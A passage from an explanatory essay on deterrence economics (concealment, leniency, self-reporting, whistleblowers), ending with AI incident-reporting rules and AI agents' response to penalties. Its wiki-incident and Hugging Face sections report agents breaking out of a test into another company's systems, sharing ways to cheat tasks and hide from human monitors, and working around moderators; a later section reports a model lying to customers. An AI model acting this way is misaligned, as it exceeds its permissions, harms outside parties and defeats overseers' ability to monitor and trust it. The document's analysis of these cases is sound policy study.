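He warns that making concealment harder may lead violators to put more effort into it. In the first example, if each dollar spent on hiding were half as effective, so that *p*(*x*) = 0.5 · exp(−*x*/20), a firm facing a $100 million fine would spend $18 million on hiding instead of $16 million. The expected fine would double to $20 million, so deterrence would improve, but the firm would also waste more money on hiding. A firm facing a $50 million fine would instead cut its spending from $9 million to about $4.5 million.

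Detection that hiding can't affect works better. Suppose violators always face at least a 10% chance of detection, and hiding can reduce only the other 40 percentage points, so that *p*(*x*) = 0.1 + 0.4 · exp(−*x*/10). Firms then spend less on hiding at every fine large enough to make them hide, and the expected fine rises by $1 million for every $10 million added to the fine. For the $30 million harm, the formula now gives a $200 million fine and a 15% chance of detection. Random audits can provide the 10% minimum if auditors use a test that the violator hasn't prepared for, as the researchers did when they tested Volkswagen's cars on the road.

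### How a larger penalty can increase the harm

In the examples so far, a firm either commits the violation or doesn't, and a larger fine never makes the violation more attractive. A firm that can also choose how serious the violation will be may react differently. *Deterrence and avoidance* (Nussim and Tabbach, 2009) shows that harsher punishment or more enforcement can increase crime when offenders can avoid punishment.

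Suppose a factory gains $20,000 by dumping one tonne of waste and $26,000 by dumping two. Inspectors have a 50% chance of catching the factory. It can spend $12,000 on false records that lower this chance to 10%, however much it dumps. The fine is a fixed sum per tonne. The last two columns show the factory's gain after subtracting the expected fine and the cost of any false records.

| Factory's choice | Net gain with a fine of $16,000 per tonne | Net gain with a fine of $30,000 per tonne |
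|---|---|---|
| One tonne, not hidden | $12,000 | $5,000 |
| Two tonnes, not hidden | $10,000 | −$4,000 |
| One tonne, hidden | $6,400 | $5,000 |
| Two tonnes, hidden | $10,800 | $8,000 |

At the lower fine, the factory openly dumps one tonne. The higher fine makes the false records worth buying, and once the factory has them, the second tonne adds only $3,000 to the expected fine and brings in another $6,000. The factory is worse off than before but dumps twice as much. A fine of $100,000 per tonne would stop the dumping, provided the factory couldn't buy better concealment. A regulator that raises fines gradually could therefore see the harm grow before it shrinks.

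Nussim and Tabbach find that making legal alternatives more attractive reduces both crime and avoidance, so it doesn't have this drawback. If the factory could earn $9,000 by treating the waste legally, it would choose that over hidden dumping with a $30,000 fine, and it would have no reason to falsify records.

Cartels face a similar choice about how far to raise prices. *When Tougher Antitrust Enforcement Leads to Higher Overcharge* (Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues, 2013) models a cartel that chooses how much to add to the competitive price (the overcharge) and how much to spend on secrecy. Any member can report the others in return for a lower fine, so the cartel holds together only if each member gains more from staying in it than from reporting it.

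A higher fine for every cartel, whatever its overcharge, makes membership less valuable. To keep its members, the cartel spends more on secrecy, which lowers the chance of detection. In the basic version of the model, the authorities also take back the illegal profit when they catch a cartel. Because detection is now less likely, members have a better chance of keeping the profit from a bigger overcharge, so they raise prices further. They lower prices instead if the fine rises more steeply with the overcharge while its general level stays the same, because a bigger overcharge then adds more to the fine.

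The perverse effect occurs only when the threat of reporting is what limits the cartel. Without a reporting programme, the main danger to the cartel is that one member will undercut the others, and a bigger overcharge makes that more tempting. In the model, a higher fine then always lowers the overcharge. The perverse effect is also weaker when members can keep their past profits after being caught.

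Jensen and colleagues worry about how actual fines are set. American guidelines start from 20% of the affected sales, and the European Union caps fines at 10% of a company's total turnover, but neither figure closely tracks the overcharge. As evidence that cartels invest in secrecy, they cite members who used encrypted messages and unregistered phones, and who met in Switzerland to avoid the EU authorities. They don't test whether higher fines raised cartel prices, so that result remains a theoretical possibility.

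### Companies that stop looking for violations

A company is often better placed than the state to notice what its employees are doing. But vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, can weaken the company's incentive to look. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen 1994) identified this problem, and *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997) developed it further. Monitoring saves the company money by deterring some employees, but it also produces evidence of the violations that still happen, which makes the company more likely to pay for those.

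Suppose a company's employees commit ten violations a year, each doing $10,000 of harm, and the state detects 10% of them. If the company monitored its staff, violations would fall to six, but its records would help the state detect 40% of those. Monitoring would also save the company $70,000 a year, net of its cost, by catching theft and mistakes.

| Fine per violation | Expected fines without monitoring | Expected fines with monitoring | Company's decision |
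|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $25,000 | $60,000 | Monitors, as the extra $35,000 is less than the saving |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $240,000 | Doesn't monitor, as the extra $140,000 is more than the saving |

Both fines satisfy the multiplier formula, the lower one at a 40% detection rate and the higher one at 10%. A regulator that applied the formula at a 10% detection rate would choose the higher fine, and detection would stay low because the company would have no reason to monitor. The lower fine would lead to four fewer violations a year than the higher one.

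Larger fines don't discourage a company from monitoring if monitoring deters enough violations. If monitoring cut violations from ten a year to two, the company would expect to pay for 0.8 violations a year instead of one, and larger fines would make monitoring more attractive. Arlen and Kraakman also distinguish monitoring from measures that prevent violations without making them easier to detect, such as locking up dangerous materials or basing pay on long-run profits. Strict liability encourages these measures without the perverse effect it can have on monitoring.

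Investigations are especially problematic because they take place after the violation. A company can announce that it will investigate every suspicion, but once a violation has occurred, investigating may only increase what the company has to pay. Employees who understand this won't believe the announcement, so it won't deter them. Hamdani and Klement extend the concern to professional partnerships, such as accounting firms, arguing that penalties harsh enough to threaten a firm's survival might discourage its members from monitoring one another.

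Arlen and Kraakman propose charging the usual multiplied penalty to a company that did its duty to monitor, investigate and report, and considerably more to one that didn't. In the example, the $100,000 fine would have to come with an additional penalty for failing to monitor, large enough to outweigh the $70,000 advantage of not looking. This requires courts to judge whether a monitoring programme is adequate, which is harder than counting violations.

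### Inspectors who inspect less

Inspectors can also react to a penalty. Economists study this with an inspection game, in which a firm decides whether to violate a rule and an agency decides whether to inspect, neither knowing what the other will do.

Suppose an inspection costs the agency $1,000, and catching a violation is worth $10,000 to it. Inspecting pays only if more than 10% of firms are violating the rule. A firm gains $5,000 from a violation and loses $50,000 if caught, so violating pays only if the chance of inspection is below 10%. In equilibrium, 10% of firms violate the rule and the agency inspects 10% of the time, which leaves both sides indifferent. If fewer firms violated, the agency would stop inspecting, and firms would start violating again.

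Now raise the penalty to $500,000. A 1% chance of inspection is enough to make firms indifferent, so the agency inspects 1% of the time. The violation rate is still 10%, because it depends on the agency's costs and benefits, which haven't changed. In general,

inspection rate = gain / penalty,
violation rate = cost of inspecting / value of catching a violation.

The firm's expected penalty equals its gain of $5,000, whatever the fine. If each violation does $20,000 of harm, the formula requires an expected penalty of $20,000, which no fine can produce. Each time the agency recalculated the fine from the new detection rate, it would quadruple the fine and end up inspecting a quarter as often.

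The state can reduce violations by changing the agency's incentives instead. If inspections cost $500, the violation rate falls to 5%. The state can also bind the agency by law to inspect 10% of firms, whatever it expects to find. A penalty above $50,000 then deters every firm in the example. Becker's model assumes such a commitment, which is why higher fines work so well in it.

An agency may also keep inspecting because it wants the information. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) studies an inspector who uses records of past violations to decide how closely to look. The risk of violations changes over time, but the inspector can't see it change, and only inspections produce new data. An inspector who looks only when the current data justify it stops when the risk seems low, and then doesn't notice when it rises. In the model,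 this inspector does no better in the long run than one who ignores the data, and offenders again adjust until the inspector is indifferent.

An inspector who plans ahead also values the information each inspection provides. In the simpler game above, if each inspection also produced information worth $400, the agency would keep inspecting until the violation rate fell to 6%. Che and colleagues find that the motive to gather information can replace a formal commitment and reduce violations, but only if the inspector knows something that offenders don't. When offenders can see the same records, they adjust to each change in the inspector's beliefs and the benefit disappears.

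### Audits of deleted data

A larger penalty can also lead to more inspections if the inspector benefits from the fines. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, model audits of companies that must delete people's data from AI models. Erasing a record from storage doesn't remove its influence on a model already trained on it. Machine unlearning techniques can reduce that influence, but they make the model less accurate, so a company has reason to delete less thoroughly than it should.

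The company chooses *ε*, which measures how much influence may remain, so a larger *ε* means poorer deletion. The auditor chooses the number of tests, *m*. Each test is a statistical comparison that may miss poor deletion, and the company fails the audit if it fails any one of them. In the simplest version of the model, the probability of detection is

1 − exp(−mε).

The auditor wants better deletion, but also values the revenue from fines after subtracting the cost of testing. If each test costs *c* and the fine is *f*, the auditor's best number of tests for a given *ε* is

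m = (1/ε) ln(fε/c),

as long as *fε* is greater than *c*. Take a test that costs 1 and an *ε* of 0.2. With a fine of 10, the auditor runs about 3.5 tests and has a 50% chance of detecting the poor deletion. Doubling the fine to 20 raises this to about seven tests and 75%. In the earlier inspection game, doubling the penalty halved the inspection rate, because catching a violation was worth the same to the agency whatever the fine.

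In the model, companies delete more thoroughly when fines are larger, but each increase has less effect than the one before. With the paper's parameter values and requests to delete 5% of the data, *ε*, which is lower when deletion is more thorough, is about 0.20 for a fine of 10, 0.14 for a fine of 20 and 0.11 for a fine of 30. Each further improvement in deletion reduces accuracy by more than the last, so companies become less willing to improve.

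When fines are high and there are already many deletion requests, further requests lead the auditor to run fewer tests. Each request makes full compliance more expensive, so the company deletes less thoroughly, and poor deletion is easier to detect. With a fine of 20, if *ε* rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the best number of tests falls from about seven to 4.6, but the chance of detection rises from 75% to 90%. An observer who used the number of tests to measure detection would think detection had become less likely and set the multiplier too high.

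Lin and colleagues also compare secret audit plans with published ones. Publishing the number of tests in advance always gives the auditor a better overall result, because the auditor can commit to a plan that accounts for the company's response. But it can lead to poorer deletion if the auditor cares much more about revenue than compliance. In a related result, *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* finds that the best fine is the maximum when inspections are a surprise but may be lower when they are announced.

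The deletion model probably overstates how well large fines would work in practice. Unlike Malik's offenders, the company in the model can't spend money to fool the tests, and the auditor already knows how much accuracy the company would lose by complying. Lin and colleagues checked the assumed trade-off between deletion and accuracy on a small handwritten-digit recognition model with 7,850 adjustable values. They note that European data protection authorities imposed fines in only 1.3% of their investigations between 2018 and 2023, so even a company that fails an audit may never pay.

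## Reduced penalties for those who report themselves

An enforcement agency can encourage violators to report themselves by charging them less if they do. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that the reduced penalty should be slightly below the expected penalty for staying silent. Violators the agency has to find still pay the full fine.

Suppose a violation does $10 million of harm and the agency detects 10% of violations. The multiplier formula gives a fine of $100 million, so a violator that doesn't report itself expects to pay $10 million. If the agency charges $9.9 million to violators that report themselves, a risk-neutral violator will report. Deterrence hardly changes, because the only additional violators are firms that gain between $9.9 million and $10 million from the violation.

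The agency saves money because it can limit its search to firms that haven't reported. If 200 of 1,000 firms commit the violation and the agency inspects 100 firms at random, it catches about 20 violators and collects $2 billion. With the reduced charge, all 200 come forward and pay a total of $1.98 billion, and the agency inspects 80 of the other 800. The saving is larger when the police are already looking for the person who committed a crime, since one confession ends the search. There may be no saving when an officer watches a road for speeding, because the officer has to stay there for the other drivers.

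Processing reports costs money too. If an inspection costs $50,000, the agency saves an average of $5,000 on each violator who reports, but it must collect payments from the 90% of violators it would have missed. The scheme therefore saves money only if collecting a payment costs less than about $5,600. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that this collection cost is one reason drivers don't report their own illegal left turns.

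Firms might also admit to a small violation to avoid an inspection that would uncover a large one. Suppose a firm pays $2 million if it reports a minor violation, $10 million if it reports a serious one, and $100 million in total if it is caught lying. Falsely reporting a minor violation saves $8 million and risks another $98 million. To deter such reports, the agency has to inspect about 8% of the firms that report minor violations, close to the 10% it inspects among firms that report nothing.

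Employers can also reduce penalties for staff who admit to pilfering, and AI developers can reward a system in training for honestly reporting that it couldn't do a task.

### Savings on concealment

A violator who plans to report has no reason to spend resources hiding the violation. *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (Innes, 2001) describes this as a further advantage of self-reporting and finds that it sometimes lets the government deter violations with less enforcement effort.

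The saving can be large. In the earlier example of a violation doing $30 million of harm, a fine of $148 million led 70 firms to spend $20 million each on hiding it. If each could report itself and pay just under $30 million, the same 70 firms would commit the violation, but they would report it and the state would receive nearly $2.1 billion. If the agency charged only the expected fine of $10 million, the violation would become much cheaper, because the charge would leave out the $20 million each firm had been spending on concealment.

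Even under the best scheme, some violators don't report themselves, according to *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension* (Innes, 2000). In the earlier example of conspicuous and elusive offenders, a single fine of $10,000 left conspicuous offenders expecting to pay $5,000 for $1,000 of harm. If anyone can report themselves and pay $1,000 instead of risking the fine, the conspicuous offenders do so. The elusive offenders gain nothing by reporting and still expect to pay $1,000. Both groups then face a penalty equal to the harm, even though the agency can't tell them apart.

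### Why violators stay silent

Reduced penalties can't replace detection. If the chance of catching a silent firm in the first example fell from 10% to 1%, the firm's expected penalty for staying silent would be $1 million, so it would not report itself and pay $9.9 million. The agency could cut the charge for reporting to just under $1 million, but then the firm would pay only about a tenth of the harm it caused.

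Keeping the threat of inspection credible is also hard. If every violator reports, only innocent firms are left to inspect. Inspectors who care only about catching violations, like those in the inspection game, would stop looking, and violators would then stop reporting. Kaplow and Shavell avoid this problem by assuming that the agency commits to its inspection rate. But if inspections are sometimes inaccurate, everyone punished for a false denial in their model is innocent, because the guilty have already confessed.

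A violator also has to know about the violation to report it. Kaplow and Shavell mention a firm that doesn't realise it is using a regulated chemical. AI developers can also be unaware of what their systems have done. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI realised the agents were its own only after Hugging Face announced the break-in (Hochberg 2026, *Fixed or just hidden?*).

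Often, though, the reduction is too small to induce reporting. If the probability of detection is 10%, the reduction has to exceed 90% of the fine. A 30% reduction would attract only violators who thought they had more than a 70% chance of being caught. Kaplow and Shavell observe that actual reductions are often modest even where punishment is far from certain.

### Leniency for cartels

Competition authorities offer some of the largest reductions. In 1993 the US Department of Justice began to guarantee that the first cartel member to report would escape criminal prosecution if no investigation was already under way. Applications rose from about one a year under an earlier programme, which gave no such guarantee, to an average of more than one a month.

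A rise in leniency applications doesn't prove that leniency deters cartels, since there may be more cartels. Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) tests for deterrence using 20 years of American cartel prosecutions. In his model, the number of cartels discovered should jump when a successful programme begins, because detection improves, and later fall below its old level, because fewer cartels form. The prosecutions followed that pattern. Miller estimates that leniency cut the cartel formation rate by 59% and raised the detection rate by 62%.

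If the yearly detection rate had been 15%, for example, a 62% increase would raise it to about 24%, and the fine needed to deter a cartel would fall from 6.7 to 4.1 times its annual illegal profit. But Miller compares one country before and after a single change, so other changes in enforcement during the 1990s may account for part of the effect. He also can't observe undiscovered cartels, so his estimate of cartel formation depends on his model.

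The main objection to leniency is that it makes joining a cartel cheaper. Motta and Polo developed this argument in *Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution* (2003), but accepted that leniency can still be worthwhile for an authority with limited resources. Suppose a cartel has a 20% chance of being investigated, an investigation has a 60% chance of leading to punishment, and the fine for each member is $100 million. Each member then expects to pay $12 million. If members can wait for an investigation to open and then confess for $20 million, the expected payment falls to $4 million, and a firm that would gain $8 million from the cartel now joins.

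The authority can prevent this by reducing the discount as it gathers evidence, as Kaplow and Shavell recommend. Once an investigation has a 60% chance of success, a confession should cost just under $60 million, which keeps the expected payment at about $12 million. The American rule of rewarding only the first member to confess also helps, because a member that waits may find that another has already confessed.

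Cartel members report themselves in large part because they fear that another member will confess first. A company acting alone, such as an AI developer that conceals an incident, has no partner who might do so, although its employees could reveal what happened.

### What AI companies have to report

California's SB 53 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) and the European Union's AI Act both require AI developers to report certain incidents. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets more precise deadlines. Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the Act, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The duties apply throughout a model's life, including before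 release.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control of a model or from theft of or tampering with its weights; some deception of the developer by a model | Deaths; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
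| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
| Maximum fine for silence | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
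| Fixed discount for reporting | None | None |

Neither law follows Kaplow and Shavell's scheme. Both penalize failure to report, but neither guarantees a lower penalty for the conduct that a report reveals. The AI Act comes closer in its rules for other violations, such as those involving high-risk systems. Authorities setting fines for those violations must consider whether the company reported the violation itself. Article 101, which governs fines for general-purpose models, doesn't list that factor, although it requires the Commission to take account of commitments made under the code.

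Whether reporting lowers a developer's expected costs therefore depends on the report's other consequences. Suppose an incident would cost a developer $50 million in lawsuits and lost business if it became public. Suppose also that reporting raises the chance of that from 10% to 30%, because California exempts reports from public records requests but lets officials share them with the legislature and the federal government. Reporting then costs an expected $15 million. Staying silent costs an expected $5.1 million (10% of $51 million), even if the state imposes its maximum fine of $1 million whenever it discovers the incident.

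More generally, let *L* be the loss from publicity, *p* the chance of discovery after silence and *q* the chance of publicity after a report. Reporting is cheaper only if the fine for silence is greater than

L (q − p) / p.

In the example this comes to $100 million, a hundred times the Californian maximum. The European maximum is high enough for a large company. It would be about $2 billion for one with Anthropic's recent sales, so the Commission could make reporting worthwhile with a fine of around 5% of that. In either place, a jury that learned of the concealment might also award punitive damages where the law allows them, which would make concealment more expensive.

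Both sets of deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident. A developer that avoids looking may never have anything to report.

### The wiki incident

Neither set of rules clearly covered a case that became public in September 2026. OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, as a message board for roughly two months. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that they made more than 15,000 edits, sharing ways to cheat on the tasks OpenAI had set them and to hide their behaviour from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others.

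The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, exposed the episode. They found that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, and inferred that the company had discovered it and shut the agents down. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) says that OpenAI officials had known for weeks but kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them not to talk.

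OpenAI confirmed the incident the day after the first Reuters story. It said it had regarded the episode as misalignment (a system's failure to follow human intentions), similar to cases it had already disclosed. It added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour and that OpenAI and others needed to be more open. The company denied that its lawyers had pressured employees but did not say when it had learned of the incident.

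OpenAI had signed the European code, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out, but a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. In the United States, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that existing transparency laws wouldn't cover such events. California's provision on deception comes closest to covering them, but it applies only if a model's deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

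Vague categories lower the expected penalty for not reporting an incident. If a regulator has a 10% chance of discovering an incident and a 30% chance of establishing that the developer had to report it, the chance of a fine is 3%. If the law clearly doesn't cover the incident, the chance is zero, and a company that reports voluntarily risks bad publicity for no legal benefit. OpenAI would have faced more bad publicity than usual, because the Hugging Face break-in had already led members of Congress to ask whether there had been similar cases.

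On 16 September OpenAI published its own reporting rules and disclosed six more incidents. Under the rules, as described in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can flag a suspected case. The company aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, while complex cases take longer. The rules go beyond what the law requires and cover incidents that hurt nobody. But OpenAI decides which cases qualify, and no regulator can fine it for leaving one out.

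Outsiders could discover the wiki incident because the agents had used a public website, and the researchers could rebuild deleted pages from its edit history. One of the six incidents disclosed later involved models exchanging messages through OpenAI's internal file repository. If the company had not disclosed that one, the public could probably have learned of it only from an employee.

### Whistleblowers

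An employee who may talk makes silence riskier for the company. Suppose each person who knows about an incident has an independent 2% chance of telling the authorities. If *n* people know, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

With five people, the chance of discovery is about 10%, and with 50 it is 64%. In the example of the $50 million loss, a 64% chance raises the expected cost of silence to about $33 million, well above the $15 million cost of reporting. The developer would then report even under California's $1 million maximum penalty. But employees don't decide independently, since they share loyalties and often own stock in the company, so the true chance may be much lower.

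SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a breach of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees in other jobs don't get these protections, although general California law protects people who report illegal conduct. The European code also commits its signatories to protect whistleblowers, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes.

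OpenAI promises in its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) to protect staff who raise concerns in good faith. Under its September rules, employees who think the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership if others overrule them. An appeal helps if a middle manager is blocking disclosure, but much less if senior leaders want silence, as the unnamed employees alleged about the wiki.

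The company and its staff may also have different reasons to confess. Angelucci and Han observe that when companies report themselves, the authorities often spare the employees involved too, whereas programmes for employees who report are rare and do not treat the employer in any systematic way. If an employee's report leaves the company facing the full penalty, managers who suspect that an employee is about to report have a reason to do so first, as members of a cartel do.

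Protection from retaliation only limits what whistleblowers lose, so some agencies also pay them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2012) found in laboratory experiments on price-fixing that leniency alone deterred some cartels but stabilised those that survived. Rewards led participants to report cartels systematically and brought prices down. Copying the SEC's percentages would achieve little under SB 53, because 30% of a $1 million fine is $300,000, and an employee forced out of a leading AI company could lose far more.

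## Whether people and AI agents respond to expected penalties

The multiplier formula treats a 1% chance of losing $100,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $1,000, since both cost $1,000 on average. But many people have a preference, some for the certain loss and others for the gamble, and few know their true chance of getting caught. AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, may be able to calculate an expected penalty exactly and still not act on the result.

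### Risk aversion

Consider a person who would pay up to $62,000 to avoid a coin toss that might cost $100,000. A risk-neutral person would pay only $50,000. Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, describes such preferences with the equation

e^(ab) = 1 − p + p · e^(af),

where *b* is the certain loss that seems as bad to the person as a fine *f* with probability *p*, and *a* measures how much the person dislikes risk. For the person in the example, *a* is 0.01 when amounts are in thousands of dollars. A 1% chance of losing $100,000 is then as bad as a certain loss of about $1,700. A fine of about $70,000 at that probability would deter as well as a certain fine of $1,000, so a multiplier of 100 is too high.

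The risk of a large fine also harms people, even if they are never fined. Polinsky and Shavell (1979), in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, examined acts that some people ought to commit because they gain more than others lose. Those people go ahead and then live with a small chance of a ruinous fine, and their exposure to that risk benefits nobody. The best fine may therefore be below the maximum, with more detection to make up the difference.

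Kaplow extends the argument to acts that nobody should commit. In one of his examples, with his units read as $10,000 each, an act does $10,000 of harm and each person has $120,000. Nine people in ten would gain $1,000 from the act, and the tenth would gain $10,000. Either a 4% chance of a $22,400 fine or a 0.6% chance of a $98,400 fine is enough to deter the first group, although the expected fines are only $896 and $590. Given what detection costs in the example, $98,400 is the best fine, even though offenders could pay about $119,000. A larger fine would save a little more on detection, but it would impose more risk on the people who gain $10,000, who offend anyway. If detection is cheap enough to deter everyone, Kaplow finds that the maximum fine is best, because nobody then bears the risk.

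### Mistaken beliefs about detection

In a 2005 survey, Kleck and colleagues asked people how often the police make an arrest for various crimes. Buechel, Feess and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Optimal law enforcement with sophisticated and naïve offenders*, report that respondents estimated the arrest rate at 37.9% for burglary, when it was 14.2%, and at 51.9% for murder, when it was 90.2%. If the penalty for burglary were based on the true rate, it would be seven times the harm, and someone who shared the respondents' belief would expect to pay 2.7 times the harm.

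People seem to overestimate the risk of being caught more often than they underestimate it. A model by D'Antoni, which Buechel and colleagues summarise, may explain why overestimates last. People who underestimate the risk are more likely to offend and so learn what it really is, while those who overestimate it stay within the law and never find out that they were wrong.

Errors in judging the probability of detection can matter even if they average out to zero, and Bebchuk and Kaplow showed in 1992 that a very high fine makes their effects worse. Suppose an act does $1,000 of harm and everyone misjudges the probability by half a percentage point, some too high and some too low. If the true probability is 50% and the fine is $2,000, people expect to pay either $990 or $1,010. If the true probability is 1% and the fine is $100,000, they expect to pay either $500 or $1,500. Someone who underestimates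 the probability may then commit the act for a gain of $600, while someone who overestimates it may give up a gain of $1,400. The argument depends on errors staying about the same size in percentage points. If people misjudged every probability by half its value, the two policies would do equally badly.

Beliefs also change slowly when enforcement changes. Suppose an authority doubles the detection rate from 10% to 20% and, following the formula, halves the fine for a $1,000 harm from $10,000 to $5,000. Offenders who notice the new fine but still believe in the old detection rate expect to pay only $500. An authority can correct these beliefs faster by publicising the change in enforcement, as Frankfurt's transport authority did when it announced 52% more ticket inspectors.

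Publicity isn't always in the authority's interest, however. In Buechel and colleagues' model, some offenders know the true detection rate and others rely on a fixed impression of it. The authority does best either by enforcing heavily and publicizing it, or by enforcing lightly and keeping quiet, so that exaggerated fears of detection provide some of the deterrence. If it keeps quiet and also sets a very high fine, people who overestimate the detection rate may give up acts whose benefit to them exceeds the harm caused.

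### Certainty and severity

Raising the detection probability by 10% increases the expected penalty by the same amount as raising the fine by 10%. A risk-neutral person should respond equally to both changes, and a risk-averse person should respond more to the larger fine. But in a 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found much stronger evidence that the certainty of apprehension deters crime than that the severity of punishment does.

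Much of the evidence on severity concerns prison sentences that were already long. For an offender who cares little about the distant future, a 20-year sentence is hardly more of a deterrent than a 15-year one, so this evidence doesn't carry over easily to fines.

Another explanation is that getting caught is costly even before the court sets a penalty. If an offender faces a $1,000 fine and would also lose $1,000 in earnings after an arrest, doubling the chance of arrest doubles the total expected cost, but doubling the fine raises it by only half. Where *s* is that additional loss, the fine that makes an offender's expected loss equal the harm is

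f = h/p − s.

With a $1,000 harm, a 10% detection probability and a $4,000 additional loss, the fine would be $6,000 instead of $10,000.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (2012), the economist Lana Friesen found that raising the fine deterred participants more than raising the chance of punishment, when both changes produced the same expected penalty. Risk aversion predicts this result. In a 1995 price-fixing experiment by Block and Gerety, students also responded more to the size of the penalty, but prisoners responded more to the chance of it.

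Traffic data also suggest that responses depend on who is offending. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when either the fine or the chance of getting caught went up. Drivers with convictions for violent or property crimes ran more red lights than others, but responded in the same proportion. Bar-Ilan (2000), in *The Response to Large and Small Penalties in a Natural Experiment*, found that very large penalties with a very low probability didn't fully deter. His figures imply that some offenders prefer such a gamble to a more ordinary penalty.

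These results are compatible. Most people may dislike risk, while those who keep offending when penalties are rare but heavy are disproportionately people who like risk or think they won't get caught. A large multiplier would then deter the average person well but do a poor job of deterring the people most likely to break the law.

Harsher penalties can also have less effect on people in need. In the game used in *Desperation and inequality increase stealing*, players whose resources fell below a critical level stole more. There was only weak evidence that harsher punishment reduced their stealing, and any effect was modest.

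### Fines treated as prices

People also obey rules because they would feel guilty if they didn't. The cross-country survey *What Deters Crime?* asked people how likely they were to commit each of seven offences. For speeding, running a red light, illegal parking and bribing an officer, the threat of legal punishment made more difference to people who would feel less guilty. A fine can also weaken the restraint that conscience provides, although the formula assumes that the fine adds to it.

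The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten daycare centres in Haifa. Six of the centres introduced a fine of ten shekels for parents who were more than ten minutes late to collect their children. Late pickups roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Late parents were always detected, because a teacher had to wait with their children. The usual explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be on time but came to see the fine as payment for a service.

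Suppose a parent would pay 30 shekels to avoid the guilt of arriving late. If a 10-shekel fine reduces that guilt to the equivalent of 5 shekels, the total deterrent falls from 30 shekels to 15. A fine above 25 shekels would deter more than guilt alone did, so only smaller fines risk increasing lateness.

A multiplied fine can seem small to someone who doubts that anyone will enforce it. If a parent's lateness did 30 shekels of harm and staff noticed one late parent in ten, the formula would set the fine at 300 shekels. A parent who knew the odds would expect to pay 30 shekels, but one who thought the chance of being caught was 2% would expect to pay six, and might also have stopped feeling guilty.

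### The case for rare, heavy penalties on machines

Lemley and Casey suggest that Becker's policy of rare but heavy punishment may suit robots better than people. Many people think it unfair to imprison one offender in ten for ten years instead of all ten for one year, even if both policies deter equally well, but nobody is likely to feel the same sympathy for an unlucky robot. Lemley and Casey also argue that a machine can combine the probability and size of a penalty far better than a person, so a low probability need not weaken deterrence.

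A legal penalty affects a robot only if its programmers make the penalty part of what the robot tries to minimise. If its programming doesn't account for having to give up the profits from some kind of conduct, the robot will keep pursuing them. The programmers must also correctly predict the multiplier applied to the penalty.

Lemley and Casey, writing in 2019, had in mind machines that weigh explicit costs. Today's agents are usually language models, and a company can tell them about a penalty in ordinary words without building it into any calculation. The models can easily multiply a fine by a probability, but whether they act on the result has to be tested.

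Some evidence comes from *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), which simulates a marketplace where merchants lose reputation if they attract too many complaints. The rule ignores a small excess of complaints, because some are mistaken. A merchant that calculated perfectly could lie just enough to stay within this tolerance. A language model told to do this lied far too often, and its reputation collapsed. Its lies harmed customers much more than the calculated strategy would have.

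### A purchasing agent that knows the fine

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as a company's purchasing assistant. The assistant had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. Its instructions were to keep costs down, and they included a new environmental regulation that required purchases over $1,000 to go to certified suppliers. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 and had no certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and delivered more slowly.

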